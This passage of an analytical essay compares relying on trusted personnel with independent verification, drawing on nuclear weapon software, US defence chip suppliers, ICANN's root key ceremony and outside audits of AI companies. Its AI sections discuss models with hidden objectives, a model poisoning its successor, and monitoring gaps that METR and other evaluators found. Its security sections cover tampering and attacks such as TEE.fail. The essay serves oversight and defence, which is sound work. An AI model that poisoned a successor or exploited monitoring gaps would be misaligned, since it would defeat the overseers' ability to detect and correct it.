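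An owner loses less by skipping verification when it is weak, but weak verification doesn't make the people with access any more trustworthy. If verification is weak and many people have access, neither safeguard is adequate, and the owner should give fewer people access or restrict what the system can do before relying on it.

At an AI company, the few people who install finished weights can meet most of the conditions, but the company should still run a hash check because it takes so little effort. The people who curate pre-training data can't meet them, because the text comes from strangers.

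The hardest case is post-training, where a modest number of employees shape how the model behaves. Automated auditors often fail to find hidden behaviour, so this is where the company would benefit most from being able to rely on its staff. But outside suppliers provide some of the data, and executives may be able to override the controls. The company can come closer to meeting the conditions for relying on staff by vetting its suppliers, keeping fixed copies of their data and requiring an outsider's approval for exceptions to the controls. Until it has done so, its engineers' clearances are a poor reason to skip an audit.

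### Independent analysis of nuclear weapon software

Organisations that handle nuclear weapons vet their staff, restrict access and use a two-person rule, so they seem well suited to relying on trusted people. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear certification standard, *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, requires units to certify their people under the Personnel Reliability Program before a weapon system can enter service. It also describes an independent analysis of the most critical software.

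Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual that the service updated in 2022, explains when such an analysis is necessary. It depends mainly on "critical signals", which are the commands that ready a weapon for use or make it safe again. They include arming a bomb, launching a missile, releasing a weapon from an aircraft and cancelling any of these steps. The manual has three types of verification:

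| Type | Typical software | Who does it | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety regression testing | Updates unlikely to affect nuclear functions | The developer, or someone the programme office names | Whether the update has disturbed critical signals |
| Nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation | Software that carries targeting data, and some test equipment | An independent organisation | Whether the software meets the safety requirements, assuming that any flaws are accidental |
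| Nuclear safety cross-check analysis | Software that starts, can alter or validates a critical signal | An independent organisation with special protection against sabotage | The same, plus unintended functions and deliberate sabotage |

Analysts doing a cross-check analysis must establish that the software performs each authorised function only when it has authorisation, and does nothing else. This is much harder than confirming that a function works. If a program releases a bomb when the crew gives the correct commands, the analysts would look for any other path through the program that leads to a release. A reviewer might have found the special dates in Tipton's code this way.

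The analysts read the source code and may not rely on documentation alone. They compile the code themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with the software the developer delivered, which would expose a swap like the one on Wisconsin's lottery machines. They run final tests on the same hardware as the weapon system, or on a simulation they can show is equivalent. If the developer changes software that has already passed, the analysts have to examine the new lines and every component that interacts with the changed software. They repeat the analysis if someone moves the software to a different processor or builds it with different tools.

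Most of the other rules are meant to keep the analysts independent. They must work for a different company or government organisation from the developers, with separate management and funding. They get their tools from the original suppliers, since a dishonest developer could give them a doctored compiler. They write their own tests for sabotage and don't tell the developers how the tests work. When they report a flaw, they should not reveal which test found it.

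A developer also has to wait three years or one release cycle, whichever is longer, before hiring one of the analysts to work on the same software. Otherwise a developer could learn how to get past the tests by offering an analyst a job. If the analysts find something that looks like sabotage, they report it directly to the Air Force's nuclear weapons safety office, so the developer can't quietly fix it and call it a mistake.

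The cross-check itself relies on access control. The analysts keep the code, tools and test procedures in a system that records every change so that nobody can later deny it, and they guard their own work against sabotage.

The manual is evidence of what the Air Force thinks is necessary, but it doesn't give the number of saboteurs or serious flaws analysts have found, so it isn't evidence of how well those measures work. The comparison with personnel controls is also imperfect, since the Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with weapons and may not include every contractor who writes code.

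The agencies that design and build the warheads use both safeguards too. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an August order, requires compliance with the department's Human Reliability Program, which vets people in sensitive nuclear jobs. It also requires the department and its contractors to assess whether anyone has subverted or corrupted the weapons, their components or their code. A companion order, the department's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), explicitly requires both administrative measures, such as personnel security, and technical ones.

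### Why trusted staff don't replace this analysis

How much verification trusted staff can replace depends partly on the size of the possible loss. Suppose strict personnel controls have cut the yearly chance of successful tampering to 1 in 100,000. If tampering would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, and a check that catches half of the remaining tampering is worth $5 million a year. If tampering would cost only $1 million, the same check is worth $5 a year. Trusted staff can therefore make verification unnecessary for an ordinary office program while leaving it well worth doing for a nuclear weapon.

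Verification is also needed because some software and components come from outside. The Department of Energy warned in its *Justification Memo DOE O 452.4B*, written for an earlier version of the 2026 order on security, that organisations were trying to insert malicious software or components into the nuclear weapon supply chain. Vetting a weapons laboratory's staff can't stop tampering that happens at a supplier.

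The problem may be growing, because digital parts are replacing older ones. Many US weapons date from the 1970s and 1980s, before designers used much digital technology (NNSA, 2026). NNSA, the agency that maintains the stockpile, has a ten-year strategy to protect weapons against cyberattack from design to decommissioning.

A programmer with a perfect record could also make a mistake, such as writing code that fails to cancel an arming command. If unnoticed, the bug could start a sequence of events that leads to an unintended nuclear detonation. The Department of Energy requires at least two independent safeguards against every credible sequence of this kind, in case one fails.

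The people who run the vetting may also come to trust it too much. In CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, Sagan calls the US programmes for screening nuclear personnel effective but imperfect, and warns that their relative success can lead to complacency. Independent analysts can tell an organisation about problems it would not find by looking at its own record of honest staff.

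Verification is also more practical for weapon software than for a large AI model, because weapon software has readable source code and written requirements, and the Air Force can insist on designs that analysts can examine. Several of the conditions for relying on trusted people are therefore not met, even though the personnel controls are strict.

The Air Force still tries to avoid unnecessary analysis. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts met to revise the manual, partly to give weapons programmes more flexibility. In the existing manual, the amount of verification depends on what software can do rather than on who wrote it. For example, a component that passes along an encrypted arming command can't read the command or usefully change it, so it doesn't need a full cross-check, and many of its updates need only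 regression testing.

This is a safer way to save money than relying on clearances, because a programmer can turn dishonest after passing a background check. The component still can't forge the command unless someone changes the design or obtains the encryption key.

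## Replacing trusted suppliers with verification in US defence chips

The 1985 guidance let the US Defense Department do less verification when its programmers had security clearances. From 2004 the department applied much the same idea to the companies that made its custom chips. In 2020 it announced a move to verification, but in 2026 it was still using both trusted suppliers and verification.

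### The Trusted Foundry programme

As chipmaking moved to Asia, the US defence department worried that foreign suppliers might add malicious circuits to its chips or steal its designs. In 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry Program with the NSA. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to its customers' designs. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told Congress on behalf of its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, that only one US-based company could meet the government's need for trusted, leading-edge chips. That company was IBM, and an NSA office managed the government's sole-source contract with it.

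In 2006 the programme began to include companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a government agency, accredits them by assessing the integrity of their people and processes. It accredits design firms, packaging plants and test laboratories as well as foundries. Their staff and buildings need security clearances. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a presentation promoting these companies, describes how they log everyone who handles the material and keep it in someone's line of sight.

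The department wanted the programme to keep malicious content out of its chips and to prevent secrets from leaking. Clearances are better suited to preventing leaks. A later review, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), points out that the programme "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice protects integrity. The review adds that one can reasonably assume, but cannot prove, that cleared staff haven't tampered with the chips.

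### Dependence on one supplier

By August 2014 the department had 64 accredited suppliers, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met its needs. According to industry officials, defence contractors made little use of the others. An advisory board had called for urgent action on the chip supply in 2005, yet the department's strategy still contained no alternative to IBM.

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chipmaking business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. The business had become so unprofitable that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. The companies completed the deal in July 2015, and Mak reported that the department had no near-term alternative to the foundries IBM had given up. The department had relied on IBM as its one vetted supplier for a decade. Because of IBM's decision, it contracted with GlobalFoundries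 for trusted chips and came to rely on that company instead.

The accredited foundries also fell behind. A state-of-the-art foundry cost about $5 billion by 2016, and the department's orders were too small to pay for one. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) gives another reason: the most advanced foundries need engineers so specialised that they have to recruit worldwide. A foundry that met the department's security rules could not compete commercially, so none of the most advanced foundries were accredited.

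GlobalFoundries received accreditation for its 12-nanometre process in March 2023, when other companies were already mass-producing 3-nanometre chips. The department had no plan to accredit any more advanced process.

### The turn to "zero trust"

In May 2020 the department's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The department would adopt "zero trust", assuming that nothing it bought was safe and validating everything before use.

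The failure was that the department couldn't get modern chips. Neither the Inspector General's report nor the later review describes anyone tampering with a chip at an accredited foundry. The case is strong evidence that access control can become too expensive when the owner is a small customer, but it isn't evidence that vetted staff betrayed the department.

Zero trust comes from computer networks, where software can check a user's identity and permissions at every request. *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a white paper from the trade association NDIA, called it an "unproven concept" for hardware, with unknown costs and effectiveness, and recommended using it alongside accredited suppliers. Two of the paper's 11 principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had a business interest in keeping accreditation. The criticism was still fair, because the department had announced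 the new approach before working out how to apply it to a chip.

### How quantifiable assurance works

The department called its new method quantifiable assurance. As the DoD Inspector General describes it, each programme that needs a custom chip goes through four steps:

1. Analyse the threats to the chip, including how serious each one is.
2. Choose countermeasures and plan how to carry them out.
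3. Justify accepting whatever risk remains.
4. Have independent experts evaluate whether the analysis and the plan are complete and correct.

Suppose engineers are designing a chip for a missile's radio and want to use a ready-made circuit block from another company. One threat is that someone at that company has hidden a backdoor in the block. To counter this, the engineers could have a separate team test the block and confirm that the same version appears in the final layout. The team might miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, so the programme's managers would have to explain why that risk is acceptable. The independent experts might then notice that nobody had considered the software used to draw the layout.

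Much of the evidence comes from records that factories already keep for quality control. An unexplained delay in production could mean somebody had time to tamper with a batch. A record showing that the factory treated one customer's batch differently would also deserve investigation. The approach is mostly process verification, although a programme can also have a laboratory examine the finished chips.

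Even with verification, the department still has to trust whoever keeps the records, because the factory being checked produces the data. Coleman therefore overstates the difference by describing the use of trusted suppliers as trusting humans and verification as trusting data.

The word "quantifiable" was also too strong. The review concluded that assurance can be evaluated from evidence but not measured. In the department's main trial of the method, analysts treated all threats as equal instead of estimating how likely or damaging each one was.

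### Trying it on real chips

The method began with a new chip for military GPS receivers. The chip needed technology that no accredited supplier offered, and officials refused to exempt it from the rule requiring one. The programme's managers wrote an analysis of how they could protect the chip in a commercial factory, and the department eventually approved it.

Part of the solution was to leave a chip's military functions out during manufacture and program them in afterwards, so that the factory had less to steal. In August 2019 the State Department confirmed that a chip made this way does not fall under arms export restrictions until someone adds those functions. Leaving them out protects secrets well, but it doesn't stop the factory from adding a malicious circuit.

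Getting access to the technology took more than two years. By 2023 the chip was still in design and verification, and the design files the government received were missing some of the purchased circuit blocks because of licensing and confidentiality agreements. This limited the government's ability to rebuild the design and check it independently. The department had permission to use a commercial factory in exchange for verification, but it couldn't do all of the verification.

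In a larger trial led by Microsoft, chip design began in November 2021. BAE Systems and Raytheon designed three chips, which Intel and GlobalFoundries manufactured. The companies were already collecting nearly all the necessary data. Reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities. However, the companies compiled the data by hand in different formats, and some licences required permission for each named person who wanted to see the data. Reviewers also struggled to match records to one another, such as a list of purchased circuit blocks to the chip's floor plan.

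These results show the method is workable for some chips. Coleman gives no figure for how much deliberate tampering the checks would catch. The trial also covered only the lowest of three planned assurance levels and left out packaging.

### What the Inspector General found

Congress had ordered the department to set security standards for its chips by 1 January 2021 and, from January 2023, to buy only chips that met them. The department began serious work on quantifiable assurance in July 2020 and missed the first deadline. In October 2021 it was still consulting other agencies and industry on draft standards. Officials blamed the late start, the pandemic and staff turnover.

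The DoD Inspector General also found that the department's laboratories didn't have enough capacity for the requests they received. Each laboratory had its own chain of command, and the official in charge of microelectronics had no authority to decide whose chips they should examine first.

The department had wanted the NSA to co-lead the work with a Navy centre and to analyse the threats, the first step of the method. In April 2021 the NSA declined to co-lead because it could not expand quickly enough. Its later cost estimate covered a supporting role but not full leadership of the effort.

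These findings show problems with the department's preparations more than with verification itself. The Inspector General did not judge which model protected chips better. But the shortage of experts matters to any organisation considering the same move. Accreditation leaves much of the work to the supplier, while verification requires the buyer to have or hire people who can understand the evidence. A buyer that relaxes vetting before it has enough of these people may end up with neither safeguard.

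Officials also disagreed about whether the aim was to end supplier accreditation. Documents from 2020 said that the department would replace outdated rules based on the trusted foundry model, and that accreditation was being phased out. By February 2022, the research and engineering office said that quantifiable assurance had never been meant to replace accreditation, and that using an accredited supplier would count as one of the countermeasures.

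### The demand for proof

In April 2022 a deputy under secretary objected that the department could not plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method gave at least as much protection as the trusted foundry model. A congressional committee replied that proving any security model is fundamentally difficult, and that the department might be creating an "insurmountable hurdle".

The committee had a point, because nobody had proved the old model by that standard either. Neither method's rate of undetected tampering is public, and it would be very hard to measure. Investigators would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen chips and find no tampering to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 chips has a malicious change, because 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 5%. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph a single 28-nanometre chip. At that speed,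 30,000 chips would take one microscope more than 120 years, and it could still miss some changes.

The deputy under secretary's caution was reasonable in one respect, because accreditation had years of practice behind it and the new method was still a prototype with unknown effects on cost and schedule. That is a good argument for a gradual transition, but not for waiting until someone produces a proof that may be impossible.

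A more practical test would be to plant the same harmless changes at an accredited foundry and at a commercial one that uses quantifiable assurance, then count how many each set of controls stopped or detected. This would show which controls are better at catching tampering, though not how often real insiders attempt it. Without such a test, other owners can't learn from the department's experience which method is safer.

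### The panel of 27 experts

The committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, for an independent review. She assembled 27 experts from government, universities, defence companies and the chip industry, who reported in August 2023. She calls the choice between the two methods a "false dichotomy" in the U.S. Air Force's *DoD releases findings from independent panel review of Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*.

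The panel recommended trusted foundries for classified parts, quantifiable assurance for parts that need higher integrity, and a third set of rules for export-controlled parts. A classified chip that also needs higher integrity would get both of the first two protections, because clearances can't show that a chip matches its design, and even the best assurance data can't satisfy a law that forbids uncleared people from seeing a classified design.

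The usefulness of each safeguard also depends on the factory's age. The panel expected data checks to add little in older factories, which have little automation, depend on people and produce few useful records. It thought clearances and escorts would be expensive to impose on the newest, highly automated factories and would add little there.

The panel also rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, given the protections then available:

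| Stage | Risk of tampering | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | High | Depends on the programme |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the programme |
| Manufacturing the masks (stencils for the circuit) and the wafers | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing the finished chip | High | Medium to high |
| Loading settings and software | High | Depends on the programme |

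By these ratings, the department had concentrated on one of the safer stages. The panel thought altering a chip inside a state-of-the-art factory without detection would be extremely difficult, and advised against prioritising extra security there. It wanted more spending on design, packaging, testing and configuration.

That advice is plausible, but the ratings are expert judgements, and several panel members worked for chip companies that would benefit from fewer restrictions on commercial factories. The look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found are a reason for some caution, because a factory could swap them without the change showing in microscope images. The panel also relied on production records, but it published no test of whether those records would expose such a swap.

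Both methods also leave out most of the chips the department uses. The vast majority are ordinary commercial products, and the department orders custom chips only as a last resort. Quantifiable assurance, as the department was developing it, did not cover ordinary commercial chips.

### Policy since the review

The Department of Defense still prefers accredited suppliers for custom chips. Its *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires programmes with critical systems to use them. If none is available, another source needs approval from the head of the military service or agency, who must first consider the risks. This policy is close to the old rule but has a clearer process for exceptions.

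In June 2025 the Department of Defense gave verification a more secure place in its policy, calling it "evidence-based assurance". *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets services and agencies meet their needs through accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance or another approved method, alone or in combination, although custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when possible. It treats the use of an accredited supplier as evidence to consider alongside test results and the chip's security features, rather than as a substitute for such evidence.

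The new name does not imply that assurance can be quantified, but a Department of Defense web page on its chip programme still used the old language in 2026, describing a "Quantifiable Assurance zero-trust based method".

Detailed instructions took longer to appear. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) introduced levels of assurance for custom chips, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* bases a chip's level on how critical it is to its system and how much damage that system's failure would do to the country. On 25 August 2026 the agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and a guide to countermeasures for the lowest level. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the catalogue has 18 categories, including compromised design software and circuit blocks from other companies.

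According to Rambus, a chip company that sells security technology, the new guide combines the two safeguards. Programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they obtain a waiver. If any of the work happens outside accredited companies, the programme should do extra validation to cover the resulting risks. For example, if a cleared team designs a chip and an ordinary commercial plant packages it, the packaging would need additional checks.

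This division of work is sensible, but it leaves a gap. When accredited companies do everything, the guide lets the programme decide whether to do extra validation, even though accreditation assumes integrity rather than verifying it. The guide also covers only chips whose failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential operations available. When the NSA released it, the guides for the two higher levels, which apply to more critical chips, had not yet been published.

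## Letting outsiders verify without weakening access control

Verification can conflict with access control because it requires giving people access, and access control works by keeping the number of those people small. For example, the government couldn't fully check its new GPS chip because licences and confidentiality agreements prevented it from examining some of the circuit blocks. The companies that own such blocks have reason to keep them secret, because anyone who can examine a design can copy it, and a verifier with the wrong permissions could even change it.

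If an owner had its own engineers do the checking, it wouldn't have to give anyone new access, but the people best placed to tamper would be checking their own work, and customers would have to take the owner's word for the result.

### Permission to read and permission to change

Much of the conflict goes away if verifiers can read the system but not change it. Suppose again that 20 people each have a 0.1% chance per year of turning dishonest. Adding six auditors with full access raises the chance that at least one person turns from 2.0% to 2.6%. If the six can only read, the risk of a leak still rises to 2.6%, but the risk of tampering stays at 2.0%.

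Biba's strict integrity rules already allow outside verification, since they restrict writing to higher-level files but not reading them. Debian lets anyone read its source code but allows only approved developers to upload packages.

The damage differs too. An owner with a protected original can restore a system after tampering, but can't take back a stolen file.

Even read-only access can threaten integrity. An auditor who has studied an AI company's data filters knows how to write poisoned text that passes them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of admitting outside evaluators: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safety rules, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the evaluation. Only manipulation is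 itself tampering, but stolen credentials and leftover access can lead to tampering if they include permission to change something, which is a good reason not to give evaluators that permission.

Permission to inspect is harder to separate from permission to modify when the technology is a physical object. An inspector who opens a lottery machine to look at a part could also replace it. The owner's technician can handle the machine instead, while the inspector watches and decides what to open. For software and model weights, the inspector can work on a copy after confirming that its hash matches that of the running version.

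### Arrangements for admitting a verifier

Owners can combine several of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What the owner risks | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether staff follow the rules, as well as what the records contain | Inspectors may see things unrelated to their task | Routine in nuclear plants and banks, new at AI companies |
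| Read-only access | The contents of code, logs and other files | Copying, or theft of the verifier's account | Ordinary software can enforce it |
| Secure room | The same files, on the owner's computers | Mostly what a person can remember or write down | Routine for classified material and some source code |
| Staged access by risk | Little at first, and more for dangerous systems or after a worrying result | Little at first, though the owner may refuse the later stages | Partly in use, without agreed stages for AI |
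| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test on data the verifier never sees | A flaw in the chip or the test could leak the data | On sale, but weak against whoever has the hardware |
| Automated pass-or-fail checks | One yes or no for each question | Very little, if both sides agree on the questions | Easy for hashes, experimental for most other uses |

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, shows a limit of secure rooms. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearances could examine the source code of equipment it sold to British networks. The centre protected Huawei's secrets well enough, but its oversight board reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. One reason was that the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in the networks. To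 confirm this, the inspectors needed builds they could reproduce from the source code.

In confidential computing, a processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's administrator can't read them. The processor also signs a statement of which program it has loaded. An AI company could supply its weights and an auditor could supply a test, and both would see only the result they had agreed to release. In 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the signing keys from up-to-date Intel servers using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access, which the company being audited usually has because the computer is in its own building. An auditor who relies on confidential computing therefore also needs some assurance that nobody has opened the machine.

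Pass-or-fail checks have been studied most for nuclear disarmament. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a warhead, but its owner can't let them see the design. Britain and Norway built a prototype device that measures an object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. The owner might worry that the device secretly records the measurements, while the inspectors might worry that it always shows green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors randomly choose one to use and others to take away and dismantle.

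Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if the verifier chooses the questions freely. Twenty questions of the form "is the number above this one?" are enough to identify any number up to a million. The owner has to limit the questions, so this arrangement is poor for finding unexpected problems. In Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, for instance, only the team that couldn't look through the training data failed.

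### The internet's root key ceremony

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, combines very strict access control with public verification in managing the keys at the top of the domain name system. This system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its root zone is a small file that lists where computers can find .org, .com and the other top-level domains. Digital signatures protect the file from forgery, and trust in them depends on a private key that ICANN keeps at two sites in California and Virginia.

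ICANN uses this key only to sign other keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, has a second key for everyday signatures, and about four times a year ICANN signs a new batch of Verisign's keys. The ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. ICANN prepares a detailed script, and Verisign sends the keys it wants signed.
2. Staff open two safes in a guarded room. One holds the equipment and the other holds smart cards in locked boxes. No single employee can open both safes.
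3. The volunteers who hold the keys to the boxes take out their cards. Each site has seven of these volunteers, who don't work for ICANN, and at least three must take part.
4. Participants compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with the records of earlier ceremonies.
5. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard drive or network connection. Participants check the hash of its software against the published one.
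6. Three volunteers' cards activate the hardware security module, a device that can use the private key without revealing it.
7. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the keys that Verisign sent, and the others compare it with the hash on the screen.
8. The module signs the keys. Staff then switch it off, seal everything in new bags, record the serial numbers and lock the safes.

ICANN streams its root key ceremonies live and publishes the video, logs and completed script. Anyone can therefore check the procedure, though only a few people can use the key. Observers can't see inside the hardware security module that holds the key, so they have to trust its manufacturer and the laboratories that tested it.

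The ceremony's safeguards also make it easier to disrupt. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe forced ICANN to postpone a ceremony. That April, when the pandemic stopped most travel, some volunteers sent their keys ahead and took part remotely, and ICANN signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three. These changes kept the system running but temporarily gave ICANN's staff more control than usual.

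The ceremony follows a script that barely changes, so a spectator can spot a departure from it. Few jobs are this repetitive, and a spectator would learn little from watching engineers train an AI model. An AI company could more easily use such a ceremony for a single short step, such as recording the protected original that later checks of the weights depend on.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

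*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that make the most capable models. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to have more access to private information and to examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

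Levels three and four aren't feasible yet. This is a serious gap if an executive has planted a secret loyalty, because that executive may influence what the auditors see. Until those levels are feasible, a clean audit is much better evidence against honest mistakes and tampering by junior staff than against tampering by the people in charge.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, and by having AI systems summarise information that is too sensitive to share. Such summaries could work, but the summariser would need checking, since a company's own model might leave out what the auditors are looking for. Their most useful suggestion for integrity may be that findings should lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, since an audit of one set of weights gives little assurance about the set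 that replaces it a week later.

The framework by Hurel and colleagues, which Google supported, describes how to give outside evaluators safe access to a model. It identifies the risks of six types of access, ranging from sending the model questions to inspecting its internals, training data and computers. Evaluators would get only the access their task requires, for a limited time.

Some evaluators want to go further and work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access equivalent to an employee's. A model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by poisoning its successor, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures rather than the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but it is right that testing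 a finished model would not reveal that staff can skip a review. For this purpose, evaluators need an employee's read access but not an employee's permission to make changes.

### What METR found with private access

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done several such reviews. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

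In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

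Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since an attacker or a model could exploit a description of the gaps. But a customer with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to know it.

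METR had deeper access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, but its redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

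Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown competitors how to speed up. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, though the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR much as the Defense Department trusted its accredited chip suppliers. A second evaluator with the same access would reduce the reliance on METR without publishing any secrets.

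### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that endorses outside auditors. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its recommendations into law.

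Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

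The dates CNA reports do not include a deadline for deciding what the auditors may see, change or publish, so a company could hire an auditor on time and show it very little. The board committees might help by receiving findings too sensitive to publish, but a founder who controls the board may also control the committee.

### Owners' objections

Companies worry most about theft. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Remedies under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

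The fear is reasonable, but the added risk is probably small at a large company. If 2,000 employees can already read a secret, six evaluators increase the number of readers by 0.3%, and employees change jobs too. Escorts seem workable. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were escorted and used company devices that never left the building. They still found several flaws in the monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

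Barring evaluators from working at two companies limits the use of the few who are qualified and prevents them from comparing one company's practices with another's. A waiting period between assignments, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for moves between auditing and industry, would protect secrets with less loss of experience.

Audits also cost money and take up staff time, since somebody has to escort the visitors, find the records and answer questions. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already let financial auditors inspect their accounts and hire hackers to test their networks. They would require more of the leading developers than of the rest, so the burden would rise with the risk.

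Some critics also doubt that auditors can do the job. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs is more specific, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

Krell is partly right, because auditors who check a sample have the same problem as inspectors who repeat part of a training run. If six people examine a random 5% of a company's records and 50 records were altered, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one record was altered, the chance falls to 5%, and they would need a lead to find it.

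Competent auditors may also lack independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. That partnership appears to conflict with the letter's condition on other significant business.

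### Testing the safeguards in operation

A clean record is weak evidence that safeguards work. An owner or auditor can test them by planting harmless changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that years without a hijacking had not revealed.

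For software, the planted change might be an extra line of code that does nothing, inserted where a backdoor would go. For an AI model, it might be a few hundred marked documents in a copy of the training data, or a test model with a known hidden behavior. A few people outside the review team should keep a sealed list of the changes, made in advance. Without that list, a real tamperer who got caught could claim to have been running a test, and the owner might forget to remove one of the changes.

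Small tests give only a rough estimate of reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted changes, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even reviewers who catch all 20 could still miss 14% of changes in the long run. To be 95% confident of a detection rate of at least 99%, they would have to catch 299 in a row. The result also applies only to changes like the planted ones, so the test should include imitations of real attacks, such as a malicious script hidden among test files, as in xz. It should also count false alarms, since reviewers could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

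Two independent reviews can also provide an estimate of the number of flaws that nobody planted. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which means there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. If both teams tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, the true total is higher.

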